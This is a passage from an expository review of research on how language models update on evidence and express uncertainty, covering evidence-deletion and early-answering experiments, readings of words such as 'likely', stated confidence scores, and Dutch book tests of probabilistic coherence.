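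Scoring a model only on its decisions about whether to close a case can be misleading, because it could guess them from the type of report. Most of the aviation and vehicle-defect cases end undetermined, while most of the others end with a cause. A rule that uses only a case's source gets 83 percent accuracy, averaged between cases that should be closed and cases that shouldn't.

Bi and colleagues therefore took cases that should close and deleted 40, 75 or 100 percent of the items the conclusion depended on. In a control version, they deleted the same number of other items, because a shorter file might make a model more cautious regardless of what was missing. The table covers 23 of these cases and shows how often models closed them, in percent.

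| Model | Full file | Other items deleted | All grounds deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 87 | 83 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97 | 100 | 93 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 87 | 93 | 87 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on example investigations | 51 | 52 | 26 |
| The same, then rewarded for correct decisions | 75 | 77 | 61 |

Gemini and the untrained Qwen closed nearly as many cases without the grounds as with them. GPT-6 Sol did much better, but the test was biased in its favour. It had written the example investigations, and the "grounds" were the items it had cited in them, so the deletions removed exactly the evidence it tends to rely on. The sample was also small, since GPT-6 Sol ran only once per case and 35 percent is 8 cases out of 23.

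A model that weighs evidence correctly may still close a case after the item it cited is removed, because other items support the same cause or its background knowledge is strong enough without them. Suppose a model's general knowledge and the rest of the file put the odds of an engine failure at 19 to 1, and the cited item has a likelihood ratio of 5. The probability is 0.99 with the item and 0.95 without it. A model that closes cases above 0.90 would close this one both times, even if it updated perfectly. Asking for a probability as well as a decision would reveal the drop.

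A general tendency to close cases, though, explains these two models' results better than background knowledge does. Gemini also closed 17 of the 41 test cases that the official reports had left undetermined, and the untrained Qwen closed about four in five.

Training on 545 example investigations reduced the habit. With all grounds deleted, the trained Qwen closed 26 percentage points fewer cases than in the control, compared with 6 points fewer before training. The effect grew with the share of the grounds deleted. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 23 cases, but a larger set of 62 cases that included server failures showed the same pattern, with a drop of 17 points after training and 2 points before.

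After training, the model was more careful about what it asserted but not much better at finding causes. It named the right cause in 56 percent of cases, up from 54. The share of its answers that presented a mere suggestion as established fell from 97 to 35 percent when graded by GPT-6 Sol, and from 81 to 11 percent when graded by Claude Sonnet 5, which was more lenient. The drawback was that the trained model closed only half of the 23 cases, even with the full file. When it left a case open, it named the specific missing evidence only about a third of the time.

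The example investigations included a running list that marked each hypothesis as open, favoured or weakened. When Bi and colleagues trained a version without this list, deleting the grounds reduced closures by only 9 points. A version trained without examples of open cases never left a case open.

The last row of the table shows why judging models by their decisions alone can be misleading. Further training with a reward for the correct decision raised the model's balanced accuracy from 69 to 83 percent, but its decisions became less dependent on the evidence. The drop after deletion shrank from 26 points to 16, and from 23 points to 5 on 20 cases where the deleted facts didn't seem to reappear elsewhere in the file.

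### Answering before the evidence is in

Evidence can also be missing because it hasn't arrived yet. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns 1,050 published medical cases into sequences of about 26 findings each. A model sees ten possible diagnoses and gets one finding at a time. After each finding, it either waits or gives a final answer. Its instructions are to wait until the evidence identifies one diagnosis and then answer.

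For each case, three other models marked the first turn at which only one of the ten diagnoses remained possible, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed. In one case, a man is losing hearing in one ear. The first eight findings, about his history, eardrum and hearing, leave several diagnoses possible. The ninth, a tissue sample full of branching fungal threads, shows that he has a fungus ball in the middle ear.

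Across the nine tested models, the share of answers given before the marked turn ranged from 15.8 percent (Kimi K2.5) to 99.1 percent (Qwen3 8B). Feng and colleagues also tested seven of the models with written reasoning, which raised the range to between 94.1 and 99.7 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash's early answers rose from 25 to 97 percent, and its accuracy fell from 71 to 29 percent. Small errors in where the turn was marked can't explain this, because with reasoning on, at least 85 percent of answers came more than two turns early.

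With reasoning off, the models' early answers were right only 10 to 47 percent of the time, so they were mostly guesses. Answering early can be rational when one diagnosis is already very probable, but then most of the answers should be right.

For cases with wrong early answers, Feng and colleagues started a fresh conversation and showed the model all the evidence up to the marked turn. It then ranked the right diagnosis first in 49 to 78 percent of these cases, depending on the model. In another test, the researchers blocked every answer before the marked turn, and accuracy on the affected cases rose by 30 to 48 percentage points. In both tests, the conversation contained no earlier wrong answer, so the results show that the models could often interpret the evidence correctly, but not that they would have abandoned a diagnosis they had already given.

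Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, found a similar problem when models had to request the evidence themselves. They gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases in three rounds. The models obtained 57 percent of the available information in the first round but only 26 percent in the last. Of the first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 66 percent were still not fully correct at the end, partly because the last round required a more specific diagnosis.

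Some models instead fail to answer even after seeing all the evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in only 11 percent of Feng and colleagues' cases, but in 60 percent it never answered.

Feng and colleagues also repeated an earlier finding or inserted an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather, at various points in a case. Neither tells a doctor anything new, so the next response should stay the same. It changed in 5.5 to 34.4 percent of comparisons, a milder version of counting the same log entry twice.

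They then inserted a finding that favoured a wrong diagnosis, in a weak and a strong version. Early in a case, stronger evidence for a wrong diagnosis should raise its probability more, so a difference there isn't a fault. After the marked turn, the wrong diagnosis is supposed to be impossible, so no further finding should make it more likely. But for the median model, the strong version still raised belief in it by 26 points more than the weak one after the marked turn, compared with 20 points more early in the case. Either the models hadn't ruled the diagnosis out, or it was still possible after the marked turn, contrary to the turn's definition.

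### When a missing finding is evidence

Finding nothing can be a reason to update. If the engineer searches the whole log and finds no error message, her belief that the certificate has expired should fall from 0.05 to 0.006, because an expired certificate would nearly always have produced one. If she has only an extract that keeps one message in five, an expired certificate would leave an error in it just 18 percent of the time, so finding none should lower her belief only to 0.042.

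If a record lists an existing item with probability c, then not finding the item there multiplies the odds that it exists by 1 − c. The odds fall to zero if the record is complete (c = 1) and halve if it includes half of all existing items (c = 0.5).

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) tests whether models' answers reflect this difference. One example asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The prompt contains a list of titles, none of which includes the phrase. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, or a complete index of the main track only, the answer is unknown. The main test has 2,500 pairs of prompts in which the question and the listed facts stay the same and only the coverage of the record changes.

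The table gives error rates in percent for a basic prompt and for one that explained the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Wrong "no", basic | Wrong "no", with rule | Wrong "unknown", basic | Wrong "unknown", with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37 | 28 | 22 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 76 | 25 | 1 | 5 |

The models did worst when only the type of source showed whether the record was complete. Under the four main prompts, they correctly answered "no" for 82 to 100 percent of these complete records, but correctly answered "unknown" for at most 28 percent of the matching partial ones. They mostly treated partial records as complete. Telling Qwen to prefer "unknown" when in doubt cut its wrong "no" answers from 27 to 13 percent, but raised its wrong "unknown" answers from 13 to 31 percent. These are all small models, and larger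 ones may handle the distinction better.

The test also allows only two answers, while a Bayesian update would give a probability. If somebody searched for "calibrated retrieval" and none of the top 20 results contained the phrase, such a paper probably doesn't exist, though the search doesn't prove it. The test would count "no" as wrong, but a low probability would be reasonable. Min and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities, so we can't tell from their results whether a model that answered "no" made a sensible guess or failed to notice that the record was partial.

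The same issue affects the deletion experiment. Bi and colleagues removed items from both the index and the file, so the model had no sign that anything was missing. If the deleted item was a vehicle recall, the model might reasonably infer that there had been no recall and close the case with a different cause. The closure rate would stay the same even though the model's belief about the cause had changed completely. To detect this change, a researcher would need to compare the stated causes before and after the deletion, and tell the model whether the file is complete.

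## Words such as "likely" and the numbers they stand for

Researchers who add or delete evidence usually look for a change in a percentage or a decision. But a chatbot's ordinary answer may only describe a cause as "likely", both before and after the evidence changes. A reader has to know which numbers that word covers to tell whether the belief changed.

### What people mean by these words

*"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier psychological studies into a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. The table puts "likely" at 0.655, "very likely" at 0.853 and "almost certain" at 0.92. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) instead uses ranges drawn from a statistical summary of many such studies, and places "likely" between 0.55 and 0.70.

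People disagree a lot around these averages. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave 94 Americans sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was, in multiples of five percent. One person's answer matched another's only about 18 percent of the time. The average is most misleading for "possible". In an older review of 20 studies, it averaged 37 percent, but the answers fell into two groups, one near zero and one near 50 percent, so very few were close to the average.

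The same word also means different things in different contexts. Ulmer and colleagues review experiments in which people took a word to mean a higher probability when it described a common event than when it described a rare one. People also took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness, the more severe condition, than for insomnia, even when the two were equally common. One explanation is that listeners expect speakers to soften bad news. Any single table that matches words to numbers is therefore an approximation.

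### Reading a number from a word

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) showed eleven expressions to 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each expression appeared without a sentence around it, and the model had to give a number from 0 to 100.

On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people do and gave almost exactly the expected values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at 37. The models also gave most of the other words somewhat higher values than people did. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people, so the models treat the two words more like exact opposites, which would add up to 100. The upward bias was only about two points larger for negative words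 such as "unlikely". The abstract reports this difference, but the paper itself calls it suggestive.

Asking for an explanation along with the number usually made each model's answers more consistent, but not closer to people's. In a few cases it made the answers worse. For example, the small open model gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1 percent after reasoning about how rarely the prompt's exact text would occur in ordinary writing.

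### When the model disagrees with the speaker

In a real sentence, a word such as "likely" describes a claim, and the model may have its own estimate of whether that claim is true. Belem and colleagues put their questions about Maria and other speakers to ten models. When nobody could know whether the claim was true, seven models matched the most common human reading better than individual people did. The researchers then used general knowledge claims, half of them true and half false. The models still had to judge what the speaker believed, so the truth of the claim shouldn't have mattered much.

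Whether the claim was true mattered more for the models than for people. The six best models gave the same words numbers that were 7 points lower on average when the claim was false. For "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. If that figure is an average over the same six models, "possible" alone accounts for half of the 7-point gap, and the gap for the other 13 expressions averages less than 4 points. On a second set of 400 claims, the gap was about 6 to 17 points for all but one model. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

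A model can count its own prior twice if it reads "likely" as a lower probability when the event is rare. Suppose a colleague who started from even odds examines the server and writes that an expired certificate is "likely". If "likely" means 0.65, her judgement has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9, and should raise a prior of 0.05 to about 0.09. But a model with this low prior might read her "likely" as 0.50. The likelihood ratio is then 1 and the belief stays at 0.05, because the model has used its prior to discount her word as well as in the update.

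### Choosing a word for a belief

A model can interpret words for probability much as people do and still choose them badly. In an example from Belem and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that both described a finding as "probable". One headline said that scientists "conclude" that humans are causing climate change, while the other said that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between vaccines and autism. The second headline understates how sure the scientists in the passage were, although readers may be better off with its caution.

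Petridis and colleagues tested both directions together by giving a model a number, asking for the word that best described it, and then asking in a separate query what number the word represented. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Some of this error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only k evenly spaced values must be off by at least 25/k points on average. For GPT-5.5, which used 15 values, that minimum is 1.7. Llama 3 8B was off by 27.7 points on average, worse than the 25 it would have scored by always answering 50.

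A model can pass this round-trip test and still say "very likely" about answers that are usually wrong. To measure how often such words accompany right answers, Duan and colleagues had models answer questions using expressions of uncertainty, then fitted a number to each expression so that the numbers best predicted which answers were correct. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on science exam questions.

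| Expression | Human reading | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The last column measures how often answers marked with each expression were right, not what GPT-4o takes the words to mean, which nobody asked it. Even as accuracy rates, the numbers look doubtful. A value of zero for "likely" would mean that answers marked "likely" were essentially never right. The values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and two groups of three expressions share identical values, which may mean that the scores were rescaled or that some expressions were too rare to fit well.

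Better evidence comes from how well the words separated right answers from wrong ones. When the human table was used to convert the words to numbers, they separated the answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where a right answer got more confident wording than a wrong one only about 41 percent of the time. Fitting the numbers to GPT-4o's own usage raised this to about 60 percent.

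### The same uncertainty in words and in numbers

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared formats on short stories where logic determines whether the model should be certain. For example, a stamp is in one of three cases but not in the black one, and the model is asked whether it is in the yellow one. Two cases remain, so the correct answer is that it might be.

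The experiment tested one small model, Qwen3-4B, with written reasoning switched off. In one format, the model completed a sentence, so it could write that the stamp "is" or "might be" in the yellow case. In a second, it could answer "I don't know". In a third, it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as certain. The table shows how often the model wrongly expressed certainty in the uncertain stories.

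| Format | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected by the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| Option to say "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

In 61 of the 300 responses, the model listed the remaining options or repeated the premises, and the 14 percent figure excludes these. Counting them as not wrongly certain would lower the figure to 11 percent.

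The 80 percent probably overstates the problem with numbers. The prompt asked how confident the model was "about the answer to the yes/no question", but the model hadn't given an answer. A 5 could mean that the model was sure the stamp was in the yellow case, or sure that nobody could tell. Asking for the probability that the stamp is in the yellow case would remove the ambiguity, and the correct answer would be 0.5.

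The last column comes from an experiment in which Mazzaccara and colleagues tripled the strength of 20 internal components that pushed the model towards words such as "might". This corrected nearly all the errors in words, some of the failures to say "I don't know", and almost none of the scores. When they switched the components off, the model stopped expressing uncertainty in words. Switching off the 20 components most associated with certainty changed nothing. The researchers conclude that certainty is this model's default and that uncertain wording requires a small, specific mechanism to override it. The scores hardly changed because the model already gave the token "5" a probability of 0.95 on average. For this model at least, making the wording more cautious may leave the stated number as overconfident as before.

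### How the question changes the number

Larger models have trouble with numbers too. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of its ratings, so it was using numbers much as it might use three words. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68 percent of questions and was right on 79 percent of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85 percent of those questions.

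A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better for every model tested, but that doesn't make it better for reporting a posterior. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) found that smaller scales made models much less likely to repeat a percentage from the question but increased the models' error against the exact Bayesian answer.

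The wording of the prompt also affects stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was less stable under rewordings of the request for confidence than under rewordings of the request for an answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about attitude in the prompt raised the stated confidence of three small models and weakened its link with their token probabilities. Instructing the models to make the two match had no significant effect.

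A model's stated confidence in an answer depends on whose answer it is said to be and how it is worded. According to Kim and Kang, earlier work found that chat models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's. In Kim and Kang's own tests on five small models, replacing one correct name for an answer with the dataset's standard name raised confidence by 11 points, while replacing another model's plausible wrong answer with the correct one raised it by less than 6.

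Rewording the request for confidence doesn't always change whether a model is overconfident, though. The five models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy on average, and they remained overconfident when the researchers asked for their confidence in a quite different way.

### Asking for several estimates at once

Models favour a few round numbers, and one proposed remedy is to average five weighted estimates, as Jhang did in the experiments with added sentences. The newer experiments include problems with a known correct answer, and on these the remedy had mixed results. In a pilot with only four story problems per condition, GPT-4o mini's average error rose from 10.9 percentage points with one estimate to 19.3 with five, while Qwen3 8B's fell from 29.9 to 18.3. Both models did better than with either method, with errors of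 7.3 and 14.8 points, when they gave a single estimate first and then five in ascending order.

A larger test separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. Asking for weights raised the error on Bayesian problems by 2.75 points. But when Jhang averaged the same five estimates with and without the weights, the errors differed by less than 0.1 points, so the request itself made the estimates worse. In another task, models learned that something had happened and then had to give its probability, so the right answer was 100 percent. The five-estimate format increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2.

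When a model gives five numbers in one reply, each number after the first depends on the ones before it, so their spread can't replace repeated sampling in fresh conversations.

### A test with three claims

To find out whether a model's words, numbers and samples agree, a researcher can collect all three for the same claims:

1. Ask an open question, such as what caused a failure, in 50 fresh conversations, and take the most common answer as the claim. Its share of the answers is the sampled frequency.
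2. In new conversations, show the model the claim without saying who made it, and ask for a word from a fixed list.
3. In further conversations, ask for the probability that the claim is true. A model that has just written "likely" might otherwise simply translate its own word.
4. Convert the words to numbers with a human table, then compare the sizes and the order of the three sets.

Here are invented results for three server failures on different nights, using the midpoints of Eikema and colleagues' bands:

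| Claim | Word | Human midpoint | Stated number | Sampled frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network caused Monday's failure | likely | 0.625 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| An expired certificate caused Tuesday's | possible | 0.475 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| A broken disk caused Wednesday's | very likely | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The words and the sampled frequencies differ by 0.03 on average, and all three sampled frequencies fall within the human bands. The stated numbers differ from the words by 0.13 and from the sampled frequencies by 0.16.

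Those differences could partly come from the table, since another group of people might read "likely" as 0.75. But the words and samples both rank the disk above the network, while the stated numbers rank them the other way round, and no table that keeps "very likely" above "likely" can remove that reversal. It might still be noise, because 0.85 and 0.80 are close, so the researcher should ask for each number several times before counting it. With more claims, the natural measure is the share of pairs that change order, with ties counted separately because models so often repeat the same few numbers.

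The number of samples also matters. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) collects stated confidence and repeated answers for the same questions, but takes only three extra answers per question, so the sampled frequency can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Even if the words, numbers and samples all agreed, that wouldn't show that the model had weighed the evidence. To test that, a researcher would have to measure all three before and after giving the model a new piece of evidence and check that they moved as they should.

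### Training a model to hedge

If a model's hedges don't match how consistently it answers, training might correct them. Eikema and colleagues sampled ten answers from a model to each of 5,654 questions and measured how often each answer agreed with the others. They then rewrote the answers with hedges that matched the level of agreement, such as "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director", and trained the model on the rewritten answers.

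They scored faithfulness on a scale where 1 means that the wording always matches how much the model's sampled answers agree, and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated. Training raised the score of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78, while asking the original model to express uncertainty gave 0.58. On two other sets of questions, the trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Its accuracy fell by between 0.4 and 3.3 percentage points. These results are more encouraging than those of Kirchhof and colleagues, who trained a model to summarize all its possible answers and found that this hardly helped on new questions. But the task here is also easier, because the trained model hedges one answer and doesn't have to say what the other possible directors are.

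The choice of words is a more serious problem. The training table assigns "impossible" to any agreement of 0.1 or less. An answer that appeared in only one of ten samples therefore becomes something like "It is impossible that she directed the film", even though it may be the model's best guess. On the main test set, 34 percent of the trained model's answers contained "impossible" and another 20 percent "almost impossible". The questions were hard and the model got only 22 percent right, so low confidence was appropriate. But a reader would take "impossible" as a denial, and an agent that copied it into its notes might rule out a true explanation. A phrase such as "this is a guess" would be much better.

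Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful model can be confidently wrong. If all ten samples name the same wrong director, the training teaches the model to call that answer "certain".

### Are vague words better?

One reply is that people use vague words for good reason. Ulmer and colleagues point out that speakers can rarely calculate an exact probability, and that a number can suggest precision they don't have. Listeners may take "52 percent" as the result of a calculation, and people who are less comfortable with numbers may misread it. The models' tendency to output 95 strengthens this reply, since their numbers are often no more exact than words.

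The argument is a good one about what to tell a user who only needs a rough idea, but it isn't a reason to use a word instead of a range. "Between 55 and 70 percent" is just as vague as "likely" and leaves less room for misunderstanding.

Vague words work much less well as a record for later updates. Moving from 0.55 to 0.70 nearly doubles the odds, but the word for both is "likely". At the top of Eikema and colleagues' scale, "certain" covers everything from 0.90 up. A test result that multiplies the odds by 100 would raise a belief from 0.90 to about 0.999, reducing the chance of error from one in ten to about one in a thousand, but the model would still say "certain".

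## Probabilities that contradict each other: the Dutch book test

Some sets of probabilities contradict each other however we interpret them. For example, the engineer gave 0.37 for the network and 0.70 for "something other than the network", which add up to 1.07 when they should add up to 1.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that turns such a contradiction into a certain loss. If she will buy or sell $1 bets at the prices her probabilities imply, a bettor can sell her a bet on each claim for a total of $1.07. Exactly one bet pays $1, so she loses 7 cents whatever the cause was. If her two probabilities had added up to 0.93, the bettor would have bought both bets from her for 93 cents, and she would again have lost 7 cents.

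Bruno de Finetti's theorem, which goes back to *La prévision* (1937), is that no Dutch book exists if and only if the probabilities are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced them all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Kemeny and Lehman independently proved one half of this result in 1955, that coherent probabilities allow no Dutch book. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that the theorem is useful for testing AI models because it holds in both directions. If a researcher finds no Dutch book in a set of answers, no other check on the same answers could reveal a contradiction. The test also works on events that haven't happened yet.

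Philosophers disagree about whether the threat of a loss makes incoherence irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the engineer could refuse to bet, and that a bettor who took the opposite side of every bet would guarantee her a gain. A language model isn't betting, so the loss is best treated as a measure of how inconsistent its probabilities are.

### Earlier checks

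Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked four models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked about each event and each combination separately, then put the answers into sums that should equal zero. Two of the sums were:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

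Like people in earlier experiments, the models made larger errors in sums with more plus terms than minus terms. The larger models' errors were closer to zero, but no model was fully coherent.

A pull towards one half would produce this pattern. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suggest that people estimate a probability by counting remembered cases and sometimes misread one. If they misread one case in ten, an event with probability P gets an average estimate of 0.8 × P + 0.1. For the server, 0.37 for the network becomes 0.396 and 0.28 for the certificate becomes 0.324, which add up to 0.72, but 0.65 for "network or certificate" becomes only 0.62. Zhu and Griffiths prefer a different account, in which the reasoner combines a few samples with a prior centred on one half. They acknowledge that their data can't distinguish the two accounts, which can give exactly the same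 averages. In both, the error is systematic, so averaging many answers to each question wouldn't remove it.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested forecasts of real events against ten such rules. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, often broke even the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, failing on 58 percent of question pairs built from forecasting websites and 52 percent of those built from news articles. A contradiction counted as a failure only if it was at least as bad as giving two mutually exclusive outcomes a total probability of 110 percent.

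Some contradictions were much better signs of poor forecasting than others. Across the models, violations of the rule P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to satisfy one rule, the forecasts became more consistent on that rule, but not reliably more consistent on the others or more accurate. Testing one rule at a time is also easy to game, because a forecaster who always says 50 percent satisfies the rule about opposites.

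### Finding the most profitable bets

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, closed that loophole by testing everything that coherence requires of a set of answers at once. Their main example concerns a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its returns over the previous 60 days. In separate conversations, a model gave these probabilities:

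| Range of the return | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 |

The first two should add up to the third, but they fall short by 0.0334. A bettor therefore buys a third of a unit on each narrow range for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a unit on the wide range for 0.2722, which leaves about 0.011. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the narrow bets pays a third of a unit, which the bettor owes on the wide one. If it lands anywhere else, none of the bets pays, so the bettor keeps the 0.011 in every case.

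The bets are thirds of a unit because Andrews and Sarkar cap the total amount bet at one unit. Without a cap, the bettor could double the profit by doubling the bets, so the size of the profit would be meaningless. Filbry and colleagues avoid this problem by recording only whether a Dutch book exists.

With many events, a computer has to search for the best set of bets:

profit = max over bets b of [ min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ]

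Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the amount bet on it, which is negative for a bet against it. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The sum is the bettor's profit in one outcome. The minimum over outcomes is the profit in the worst case, and the maximum over bets is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. Profit is linear in the bets, so linear programming finds the exact answer.

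The result is also a distance, the smallest number d for which moving every stated probability by at most d can make the whole set coherent. In the example, raising both narrow ranges by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which agree apart from rounding. The guaranteed profit can't exceed d, because no bets guarantee a profit against coherent probabilities, and moving every price by at most d changes the profit on one unit of bets by at most d. A minimax theorem implies that the bettor can always guarantee a profit of d.

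The three stated probabilities are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt had listed 60 past returns. The model probably counted how many fell into each range and miscounted, since 24 and 23 make 47 rather than 49. The contradiction looks more like an arithmetic slip than a conflict between two views of the stock.

### Fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days (two stocks on each of 50 dates in late 2025). They divided returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. Excluding the impossible event and the certain one, these ranges can be combined into 14 events, and they asked about all of them. They asked each question in a new conversation that showed the past returns but not the company's name. They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models. About 95 percent came from gpt-oss-120b, the open OpenAI model they used for all the variations described below.

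The average profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral's figure means that, on average, making its 14 answers coherent would require moving at least one of them by 20 percentage points. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25, because the probabilities of the four ranges would then total 2 instead of 1, and each would have to fall by 25 percentage points. Mistral was therefore not much more coherent than a model that always answers 50 percent.

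Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Profit reliably distinguished the two models in 101 of the 105 possible pairs, but Brier score did so in only 32. The range of Brier scores is probably narrow because nobody can predict tomorrow's return much better than by using past frequencies.

The two rankings were still very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This is likely because better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which is also how Paleka and colleagues explain part of their own correlations. Making a model coherent may not make it much more accurate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses a theorem that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set improves their total Brier score whatever the outcome, but for the three probabilities in the stock example, the improvement is only about 0.0001 per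 forecast.

The older gpt-oss-120b ranked above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the order may partly reflect how much each model reasoned before answering, since each ran at its provider's default reasoning setting.

### What makes the contradictions worse

Questions about related events produced more contradictions. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about two stocks at once, such as whether the first would land in its lowest range and the second in its highest, the average profit rose by 0.0024. Part of that rise could come from the number of questions, since adding questions can only give the bettor more opportunities. So they also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the events were connected. In the closely connected sets for two stocks, four of the questions split one event into parts. For example, the probability that the first stock lands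 in its lowest range must equal the sum of the probabilities that it does so while the second stock lands in each of its four ranges. These sets scored 0.0010 higher than loosely connected ones, and similar sets covering two days scored 0.0021 higher.

Irrelevant remarks increased incoherence more, raising the profit about tenfold in the worst cases. The researchers inserted one of seven notes from the user, and most of the notes increased incoherence, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent. The largest increases came from a note in which the user felt optimistic and one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70 percent.

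The gut-feeling result is the hardest to interpret. In one conversation the user guesses 70 percent that the return will land in a certain range, and in another 70 percent that it won't. A model that gives each guess a little weight will raise both probabilities. But the two guesses are different evidence, and a Dutch book shows a contradiction only if the evidence is the same. The coffee and phone battery results don't have this problem.

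Giving the model a ready-made tally of past returns reduced the contradictions, which fits the idea that it was miscounting. Telling it to count the returns and then apply judgement increased the contradictions a lot, as did adding a relevant news headline about the company.

Asking about an event and its opposite together reduced the contradictions, while pairing less closely related events increased them. When gpt-oss-120b saw all 14 questions in one prompt, the Dutch book profit fell almost to rounding error. This suggests that the model can give nearly consistent probabilities, but users benefit less because they usually ask about one event at a time.

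Averaging five answers to each question reduced the incoherence only modestly, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of the questions. So randomness in this model's output explains little of its incoherence.

### Can sampled probabilities be coherent?

That finding is relevant to a philosophical argument that no language model can be fully coherent. Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* starts from the fact that a model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. When asked how likely something is, the model assigns probabilities to possible replies, such as "30%" and "10%", then outputs one of them.

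In Goldstein's example, A and B can't both happen, and the model divides its probability among three views of how likely they are. Each view is coherent on its own.

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second view | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third view | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely reply | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

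A model that always gives its most likely reply will say 30 percent for A and 40 percent for B, as in the first view. But it will also say 30 percent for "A or B", because the other two views agree on that number and together outweigh the first. A bettor can sell the model $100 bets on A and B for $70 in total, buy a $100 bet on "A or B" from it for $30, and make $40 whatever happens. Goldstein argues that choosing replies at random is worse, because the model may then contradict itself on a single question. A person with the same uncertainty would state the weighted averages of the three views, which are coherent.

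The argument assumes that the model's replies to related questions reflect the same underlying views, and that even its most likely view has a probability below one half. Goldstein defends the second assumption by arguing that training on varied text rewards varied predictions.

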